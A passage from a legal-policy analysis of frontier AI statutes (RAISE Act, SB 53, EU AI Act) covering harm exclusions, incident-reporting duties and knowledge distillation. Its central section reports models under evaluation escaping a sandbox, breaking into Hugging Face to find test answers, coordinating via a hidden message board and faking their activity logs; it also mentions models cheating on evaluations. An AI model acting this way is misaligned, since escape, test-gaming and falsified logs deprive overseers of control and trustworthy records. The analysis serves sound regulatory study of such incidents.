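The amended Act excludes risks from a model's output when its content is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", not counting anything that foundation models provide. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the same wording. The original RAISE Act had no such exclusion, so a developer would have had to argue that repeating public facts did not materially enable the harm, or was not a substantial factor in it.

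The reason for the exclusion is sensible. A model that repeats a library book's instructions for making a poison adds very little danger, and developers shouldn't have to assess the model as though it added more.

The role of form is harder to determine. Suppose the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous are scattered across 40 scientific papers. A model collects them, orders them, drops the ones that later papers corrected and writes a single protocol. The protocol is not public, although every fact in it is. The developer would argue that the information is the same, and the attorney general would argue that its form is very different. The attorney general has the better argument, because the word "form" would be redundant if scattered facts were enough. An expert's usefulness also lies largely in choosing and ordering facts, so the developer's reading would exclude much of the "expert-level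 assistance" that the Act covers elsewhere.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes a classroom exercise at MIT that illustrates the difficulty of proving causation. Students used chatbots to test whether untrained people could get help creating a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens, methods for making them, and ways to find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Much of this information had presumably already been published. A court would need evidence of how much the chatbots added, which the exercise cannot provide because it had no comparison group working with only a search engine.

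It is also unsettled whether the exclusion applies when a model translates a public document from Russian, or explains it to a reader who could not otherwise follow it. A document behind a paywall or on a hidden website may or may not be "publicly accessible". Someone might also paste a model's answer into a public forum, and the developer could then try to claim the exclusion for its own model's output because the same text is available from a source that is not a model. The word "otherwise" suggests that the information must be available independently, which would defeat the claim.

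SB 1047 instead excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. A technical paper that only a virologist could find might fail that test but pass the newer one. But SB 1047 would have treated information from a small chatbot below its thresholds as public, whereas the newer laws disregard every foundation model, so developers cannot cite each other's models as proof that dangerous information is already available.

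A commenter on the blog post *Guide to SB 1047* proposed a much more permissive baseline, under which models would be free to do anything that human experts can already do, such as write computer viruses, and the law would cover only new abilities. The commenter overlooks how few experts there are. A model that gave a million people the skills of a few hundred specialists would add no new ability, but it would greatly increase the number of people who could misuse existing ones.

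The amended Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It further excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This last exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### Three cases under both Acts

Assume that each of these harms is large enough to count, and that only causation and the pathways are in dispute.

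A former biology student spends four months planning a pathogen attack with a model's help. The model explains why the student's cultures keep failing and how to fix them, and the release leaves 130 people seriously ill.

The original Act's weapons pathway covers this. The chat logs would show that the model was a substantial factor, and the developer's own safety testing might show that it had foreseen such misuse. The case would depend on whether the developer could have prevented the harm. The harm would be critical if the developer had left a known weakness in its safeguards, but the developer would have a strong defence if the student had found a previously unknown way around well-tested safeguards. The March 2025 draft would not have allowed that defence.

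Under the amended Act, the developer's precautions affect how large the risk was, but the Act does not separately test whether the developer could have prevented the attack. Diagnosing failed experiments is the sort of help a specialist gives, so the assistance was probably expert-level. The public-information exclusion would not help the developer much either, because no public source discusses this student's cultures. The amended Act therefore covers the case more securely than the original, although it requires a higher level of assistance.

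Four hackers use a model to find flaws in a power utility's control systems and write the code to exploit them. The hackers review the model's work and approve each stage. Their attack on the grid destroys $3 billion of equipment.

Neither Act covers a cyberattack that hackers carry out with a model's instructions. No CBRN weapon is involved, and the hackers' decisions are meaningful human intervention. The attack therefore doesn't follow a covered pathway, so causation is never considered, even though the attack would have been impossible without the model. SB 1047 would have covered it if the model's instructions were "precise". So would SB 53's July draft, which included assisting in a cyberattack.

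The attorney general's best remaining argument under the amended Act is that a model which helps criminals despite its developer's safeguards is "evading the control of its frontier developer". Because the statute says "developer or user", a model that obeys its user might still be evading its developer. But the pathway requires the model itself to evade control, and here it was the hackers who evaded the developer's safeguards.

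The result depends on how closely the attackers supervised the model. If they had given it a target and left it to work alone, both Acts would probably have covered the same damage. If the model took 5,000 steps and the attackers approved 12 of them, a court would have to decide whether those approvals were meaningful. A developer assessing its model before release cannot know how closely future misusers will supervise it. In practice, the developer will have to test for unsupervised attacks, and much of that testing will also apply to supervised ones, so the difference between the Acts may matter less for testing than for reporting and enforcement.

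**Mass fraud.** Take again the criminal whose unsupervised agent tricked 40,000 people into sending money.

Fraud of this kind requires intent, so it fell within the original Act's second pathway if the court inferred intent from the agent's lies. The developer could have replied that setting up the agent was itself meaningful human intervention, although "intervention" more naturally means stepping in after the agent has started. It could also have called the criminal an intervening human actor and demanded proof that the fraud was foreseeable and preventable. The attorney general would have answered that the agent, not the criminal, inflicted the harm. But the claim that the agent acted alone becomes weaker as the criminal's role in the fraud grows.

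The amended Act lists this crime by name and has no intervening-actor clause. Under its stricter wording on oversight, however, the developer could argue that a criminal who checked the takings every evening and adjusted the script once a week provided meaningful supervision. Even if the pathway is met, the attorney general would have to show that the thefts were a single incident.

The case is harder if a legitimate business tells an AI sales agent to maximise revenue and the agent starts lying to customers about what they are buying. No human planned a fraud. Both Acts could cover this, but only if the court treats the agent's lies as evidence of the intent a human salesperson would have had.

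### Should the list be closed?

SB 1047's list of covered dangers ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. All the later texts in the table dropped that catch-all, so they cover only the dangers they list.

The main argument for a closed list is notice: a company facing a penalty of up to $10 million, as under the original RAISE Act, should be able to tell in advance what it must avoid. It can test whether a model helps with pathogens or breaks into networks, but to test for "other grave harms" it would first have to guess what a future attorney general will think is grave. Courts often limit a catch-all to things that resemble the items listed before it, but the items in SB 1047 had little in common except their scale.

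Even the closed definitions drew complaints of vagueness. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that has supported regulation, calling the bill "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". Clark does not identify the definitions in the quotation, so it is weak evidence about this list, but an open list would presumably have made the complaint stronger.

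A closed list also limits the burden on companies and keeps the law to its purpose. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), the New York bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted other AI problems left to separate legislation. Bores said this bill was meant to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all".

The argument against the list is that people can die in ways it leaves out. The California committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 warns that hostile groups, including state-backed ones, could use AI models to attack power grids. The definition in the same document excludes such an attack if people meaningfully supervise it. The analysis also discusses mass manipulation of public opinion and the danger of many hospitals or banks depending on one flawed model, but the list doesn't include either separately. It also excludes many accidents,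 which is strange for a law about a technology that often fails in unexpected ways.

States that copy California's list of covered dangers also omit any danger its drafters left out. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3261, a separate bill from the enacted SB 315, has the same pathways and exclusions.

The omission of human-directed cyberattacks is the hardest to defend. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 both contained workable wording to cover them, and developers already test models for the relevant skills. Legislators could restore this coverage without a catch-all, for example by including expert-level help with an attack on critical infrastructure. That would give companies as much notice of what is covered as the weapons pathway does.

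The case for a catch-all covering dangers nobody has thought of yet depends on the duty attached to it. Notice of which dangers are covered matters a great deal when the law bans a deployment or requires a company to plan for a risk in advance. It matters much less when a company only has to report a disaster that has already happened, because the company can see the deaths or damage instead of having to predict them. Drafters could keep a closed list for planning and use an open one for reporting. The amended RAISE Act instead uses a closed list for both by requiring reports of harm from a catastrophic risk.

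## Which incidents must be reported, tested on the Hugging Face breach

Frontier AI laws use the same definition of harm for the duty to plan for incidents and the duty to report them. The amended RAISE Act, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" and uses that term to define a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. If legislators lowered the number of victims required for a "catastrophic risk", developers would have to report more events, even if the reporting clause stayed the same.

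A law can require a report only after the harm has happened, or also after an event that makes the harm look more likely. New York's original Act required reports in both cases, while SB 53 and the amended Act mostly require them only after the harm. The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

### Two definitions of an incident

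The original RAISE Act defined a "safety incident" as any known critical harm, or any of four kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt. The four were a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested; the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorised use of a model.

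The definition of "critical safety incident" in the New York State Senate's text of the amended Act also has four parts, or limbs. SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 use the same four.

| Event | Original RAISE Act | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Known critical harm | Harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk |
| Theft of or access to weights | If it is evidence of increased risk | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
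| Model acts outside human control | If it is evidence of increased risk | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer | No separate category | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside certain evaluations |
| Failure of controls | If it is evidence of increased risk | No separate category |
| Unauthorised use | If it is evidence of increased risk | No separate category |

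A single injury, such as a technician's broken wrist, is enough to trigger the newer provisions on weights and loss of control, but financial loss of any size is not. If an out-of-control model destroyed $900 million of equipment and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer.

It is unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". If a model helped someone release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the wind changed and only ten people fell ill, the developer would say that the risk was of more than 50 victims and that harm on that scale did not occur. The attorney general could answer that the feared attack took place and caused harm. The developer's reading is more natural, and it excludes near-disasters.

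### Deadlines

California developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both versions of the RAISE Act allow 72 hours. Illinois requires reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if severe harm is imminent, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

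California's 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to what is already a critical safety incident. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of a developer that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But an unreleased weapon has usually injured nobody, so SB 53, read literally, would not require that developer to notify anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway, but the clause was meant to guarantee that they did.

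Business groups complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this by letting a developer amend its report later. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

### What California removed

An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents. The committee's analysis lists the narrowing of some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm" among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the changes removed the duty to report a theft of a company's code unless someone was physically hurt.

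This gap is serious because a thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Under the enacted text, a foreign intelligence service could copy the most capable model in the world, and the developer wouldn't have to report it until someone was injured as a result. Even then, somebody would have to connect the injury to the theft. The information would be most useful to the government in the first few days, when the law doesn't require anyone to provide it.

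According to the same analysis, SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define" the incidents they cover. That was no longer true by September 2025, because the New York bill still covered near misses and the amendments had just removed most of them from California's.

### Who can blow the whistle

The definition of an incident also affects which employees can safely complain. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. According to the committee's analysis, the amendments removed contractors, which leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people a company hires to attack its own models) with no protection under the bill.

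As the committee describes it, the law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act's disclosure rules. Neither ground requires harm to have happened already, and a reasonable belief is protected even if it turns out to be wrong. San Francisco Public Press overstates the requirement when it reports that employees are protected only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe.

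The narrow definition weakens the second ground, because a developer that doesn't report stolen weights has broken no reporting rule if nobody was hurt. An employee who reveals the theft therefore can't point to a violation and would have to argue that it created a substantial danger of catastrophe, which is much harder for one person in a large company to judge.

### The breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous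 cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Pho (2026) reported the findings of a later investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

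OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. But the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

California's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force. Snow's view matters because his office receives the reports, but it doesn't settle what the law requires. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the breach.

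### Three limbs that need a victim

Three of the four limbs clearly do not apply. The breach was a clear loss of control, but the loss-of-control limb does not apply because no one was killed or injured. The weights limb does not apply for the same reason. It probably would not apply anyway, because public accounts describe agents acting over a network, not someone obtaining the weights of an OpenAI model.

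The breach falls outside the disaster limb only because it did too little harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the pathways in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, which suggests it was far below $1 billion.

### Was it deception?

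The remaining category of reportable incident comes much closer to fitting the breach. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count, and the incident must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deception but could not tell. The agents might have just tried everything that could solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden their efforts. The faked logs greatly reduce that doubt. Developers use logs to find out what their agents have done, and falsifying them is a standard way to defeat monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were pursuing a high score and not trying to subvert anything. That argument is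 weak because subverting monitoring can be a means to another goal, as when a burglar disables an alarm in order to steal.

Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. In the part of its later statement to Mission Local that the site quoted, the office did not reconsider the deception criterion in light of the logs.

People read the evaluation exclusion in opposite ways. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A broad reading supports this. OpenAI had removed the safety filters and asked its models to defeat security controls, and hacking often involves trickery, so the models could be said to have shown the behaviour the test was meant to draw out, though against the wrong target. The word "context" also supports this reading, because everything the agents did grew out of the test.

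Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The grammar supports their reading, because "this behavior" refers back to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, and testing whether a model can break into a practice target doesn't show whether it will lie to the staff running the test.

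The narrow reading also fits the likely purpose of the exclusion. Developers sometimes tempt a model to deceive them, for example by telling it that nobody is watching, and requiring them to report every resulting deception would discourage useful tests. That reason doesn't apply to deception the developer didn't expect. The broad reading would also exempt many incidents that outsiders could discover only through these reports, because unreleased models spend much of their time in evaluations.

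Even the narrow reading leaves a loophole, because a developer could add a measure of deception to every hacking test and then claim it had designed each one to elicit both behaviours. A court could limit this by asking whether the deception stayed within the part of the test meant to provoke it, but the statute doesn't state this limit.

### Evidence of a higher risk

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and most improvements in AI capability raise the potential for harm somewhat.

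However, an incident can be strong evidence of danger without doing much damage. For example, a developer might be 95 per cent confident that its containment is sound. It might put the chance of a catastrophe in a year at 0.01 per cent if the containment is sound and 1 per cent if it is weak. Its overall estimate is then about 0.06 per cent.

Now some agents escape. Say the chance of an escape in a year was 1 per cent with sound containment and 50 per cent with weak containment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that containment is weak rises from 5 per cent to

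(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72 per cent.

The estimated risk of catastrophe rises to about 0.73 per cent, roughly twelve times the earlier estimate, although the escape caused almost no damage. These numbers are invented, and a developer could choose others that barely change the estimate. It could also say that it has since fixed the weakness, and the statute does not specify whether to measure the risk before or after the fix. But the faked logs also count against the developer here, because the danger from an uncontrolled model depends heavily on whether anyone would notice.

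The deception limb could well have covered the breach. Snow's conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the final condition, but less obvious than the quoted remark suggests. If the limb did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, so the deadline would depend on whether discovery came in July or with the irregular activity in May.

### The same breach under the original RAISE Act

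The original Act had been out of force since March, but the case would have been simpler under its wording. The agents acted autonomously in a way nobody had requested, and the failure of a sandbox built to keep models off the internet looks like a critical failure of technical controls. Either would have been enough to require a report. The categories for weights and unauthorised use probably would not have applied, since the weights apparently stayed where they were and OpenAI was using its own models.

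The dispute would then have been about whether there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". OpenAI could still have argued that the breach was far from a catastrophe. But it could not have relied on an evaluation exclusion, the attorney general would not have needed to prove deception, and the increase in risk would not have had to be material. Under this wording, the breach would probably have been reportable within 72 hours.

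This simplicity could have made reporting inconsistent. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. Each attempt is arguably autonomous behaviour that no user requested, so developers would have had to rely entirely on the phrase about evidence to separate trivial cases from alarming ones. Depending on how cautious they were, they might have sent the state anywhere from no reports to hundreds.

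New York's laws also apply only to models developed, deployed or operated in the state. If a company trains and tests a model entirely in California and Texas, those laws may not cover an escape during testing, however broadly New York defines an incident.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes including a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper,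 2025).

This definition also requires an actual outcome, so it doesn't cover near misses. But it sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount, and an indirect causal link is enough. The Hugging Face breach might qualify as serious harm to property because it was an intrusion into a company's production systems. If the agents reached Europeans' personal data, it might also qualify as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether anyone's data had been taken.

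*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but this is only modest evidence that it had a legal duty to do so. A company may report out of caution, and according to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

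The Act's definition is vague in the opposite way to California's. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are undefined or only loosely defined, and that industry has complained about this. The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields points out that it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not the separate duty on general-purpose models. A developer with a frontier model must decide for itself how much harm to property is serious.

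There is also a dispute over whether the Act applies to testing at all. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that nobody was sure how this applied to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI's models ended up in the real world even though the company had not set out to test them there.

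The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets into the real world. Uuk's reading better fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to spare laboratories from rules about products, because a model that attacks an outside company is no longer contained in the laboratory. But case-by-case assessment is little help to a developer that must decide quickly whether it has to file a report.

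### How much should developers report?

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is reasonable for incidents such as the theft of an AI company's payroll records, which the state's AI law has no particular reason to cover. But in this case the company's models carried out the attack, and a rule limited to attacks by models would still exclude payroll theft and nearly everything else the spokesperson presumably had in mind.

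A better objection is that minor reports could overwhelm officials. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena favour requiring only short reports for a wide category of events, covering those that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. Narrower categories could trigger more demanding disclosures. They also find the current law circular, because the duty to report depends on whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk, and a developer often cannot know that until someone has investigated.

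Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, though unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible, because SB 1047 listed nearly the same events as New York's original RAISE Act. But SB 1047 required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, while the original RAISE Act required only evidence of an increased risk. OpenAI could have argued that the escape revealed an existing danger and did not increase the risk. A court might have rejected that argument as too clever, but New York's wording avoids it.

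OpenAI asked California for a stronger AI law on 21 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring an injury or deception, and "could" would bring in some near misses. But it fits that one breach rather closely. An agent that wiped a hospital's servers without reading anything might not compromise confidential information. The wording would also miss agents that defeated only OpenAI's own controls and spent weeks loose in its network, because they would not have affected a third party, even though a warning would be most useful at that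 stage.

Some critics suspected OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection applies mainly to continuous monitoring and security requirements, which are expensive, and much less to a duty to send the state a few paragraphs after an incident.

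GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The others mostly concern what happens after an incident: independent investigations of serious incidents, better ways to trace agents to their developers, rules on preserving data, legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and plans to fix failures and share the lessons. The rules on preserving data might have helped in the Hugging Face case, because investigators need records to establish when a company discovered a problem.

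### Bills after the breach

Members of Congress have proposed a broader federal definition of a critical safety incident. The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and borrows California's pathways for catastrophic risk. But three of the bill's four triggers for an incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report.

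California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include expanded incident reporting, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The most direct response is AB 1, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. In the summary in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she calls it "unclear" whether the Hugging Face breach met SB 53's threshold, a more cautious answer than Snow's. AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

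The bill would also lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower threshold alone would not have brought the breach within the disaster limb, because nobody was hurt. It would make the deception limb much easier to satisfy, because a developer would have to assess whether the faked logs showed a greater risk of one serious injury instead of 51. It would also expand every other duty that depends on catastrophic risk, including those on safety frameworks, so legislators who only want more incident reports would do better to change the incident definition alone.

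Wiener supports amending SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1 in *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27*, assuming that legislators will fix its technical problems. No amendment to the reporting duty had become law by 9 December 2026, and AB 1 cannot advance until the legislature returns in January. New York's amended Act takes effect that month with the four limbs unchanged, so a developer whose models repeated the Hugging Face breach in New York would face the same argument about deception.

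## How knowledge distillation works

The other abandoned definition in New York's original RAISE Act was of knowledge distillation, in which a student AI model learns from the outputs or internal predictions of a teacher model. A student can learn much of its teacher's ability with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The definition depended partly on whether the technique was supervised learning and whether the teacher was the larger model, and neither is clear for several methods that AI companies now use.

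### What a student learns from wrong answers

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces knowledge distillation to Bucila and colleagues, who in 2006 used large models to generate training data for small ones. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who were then working on image and speech recognition at Google.

A model that classifies images gives each possible answer a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

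probability of answer i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all answers

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a BMW and scores three possible answers.

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
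| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training label for a picture of a BMW contains only the correct answer, "car". The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Over thousands of pictures, the student learns which things the teacher treats as similar, and this helps it classify new pictures.

Real classifiers are usually much more confident than this one. A teacher might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The difference is informative, but numbers that small hardly affect training unless a higher temperature makes them larger.

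Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Hinton and colleagues combined two losses, one for differing from the teacher and one for missing the correct answer:

loss = w × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) × H(correct answer, student at 1)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ p × ln q, which is lowest when the student's probabilities q match the target p. The weight w sets the balance, and the researchers generally got the best results with most of the weight on the teacher. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature shrinking the teacher's influence on each adjustment.

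Two students both score "car" at 4. The first matches the teacher's scores for the remaining answers, while the second swaps them, so that "carrot" gets 2. Both students have the same loss on the correct answer, −ln 0.87, or about 0.14. But the swap adds 0.20 to the teacher term at temperature 1, and 0.62 at temperature 2.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one setting that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.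 The network was tiny and the task was easy, but the result is a reason to doubt that inspecting the subject matter of a student's training data will reveal everything the student has learned.

### From probabilities to plain text

At each step, a language model chooses the next token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. This is a classification problem, so the same loss works at every position in a text. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

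"White-box" methods need the teacher's token probabilities or internal representations, while "black-box" methods need only its text, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Each token the teacher generates is a random draw from its probabilities, so if the image model above answered 1,000 times, about 870 answers would be "car" and about 120 "garbage truck". According to *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a student trained on enough samples has the same training goal as one trained on the probabilities directly. It gets less information from each sample, however. Keeping a model's internals secret therefore slows distillation but does not prevent it.

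The table lists the main variants in current use. The last two rows describe the relative size of the models, and developers can combine these variants with the methods above.

| Variant | What the developer needs from the teacher | Supervised learning? | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | Text | Yes | Usually the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | Usually token probabilities | Arguable | Often the teacher |
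| Reinforcement learning with a teacher as judge | A grade for each attempt | No | Either |
| Distillation between equals | Usually token probabilities | Depends on the method | Neither |
| Smaller teacher, larger student | Text or token scores | Depends on the method | The student |

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

The simplest method is to collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, and train the student to predict those answers token by token. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach when the teacher is a closed commercial model. This method is supervised learning by any ordinary definition, because every example includes a target for the student to reproduce.

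*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, compares distillation with reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces a model's successful attempts. The researchers fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, while R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The researchers also trained a base model of the same size without R1's samples, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 per cent on the same problems.

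The student's size made a big difference. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9, well above GPT-4o's 9.3 but far below the teacher. Song and Zheng report that, for a student of fixed size and training budget, improving the teacher beyond some point can make the student worse.

Scores like these measure a narrow ability. Thinking Machines warns that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This matters less in competition mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, than it would in advice on laboratory work, for example. A student with 91 per cent of its teacher's mathematics score may have kept much more or much less than 91 per cent of the teacher's knowledge of biology.

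### When the teacher marks the student's work

A student model trained only on its teacher's answers gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely contain the positions beginners get into.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts. The teacher then reads each attempt and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. In the simplest version, each token gets a score:

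score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in that context. If the teacher's probability was 0.9, the score is +0.6 and the token becomes more likely. These updates reduce the KL divergence between student and teacher, averaged over the student's own text.

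According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common implementation needs the teacher's probability only for the token the student chose. This is more information than the teacher's text provides but much less than its internals would, and a company could supply it without revealing anything else about its model. There are also black-box versions, including one described in *SODA* that uses adversarial training. Roughly, a second network learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student learns to produce answers that the second network mistakes for the teacher's.

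It is hard to say whether on-policy distillation is supervised learning. The teacher provides a target for every token, as in supervised learning, but the student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Developers implement it both ways:

- *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes fine-tuning the student directly to match the teacher's scores.
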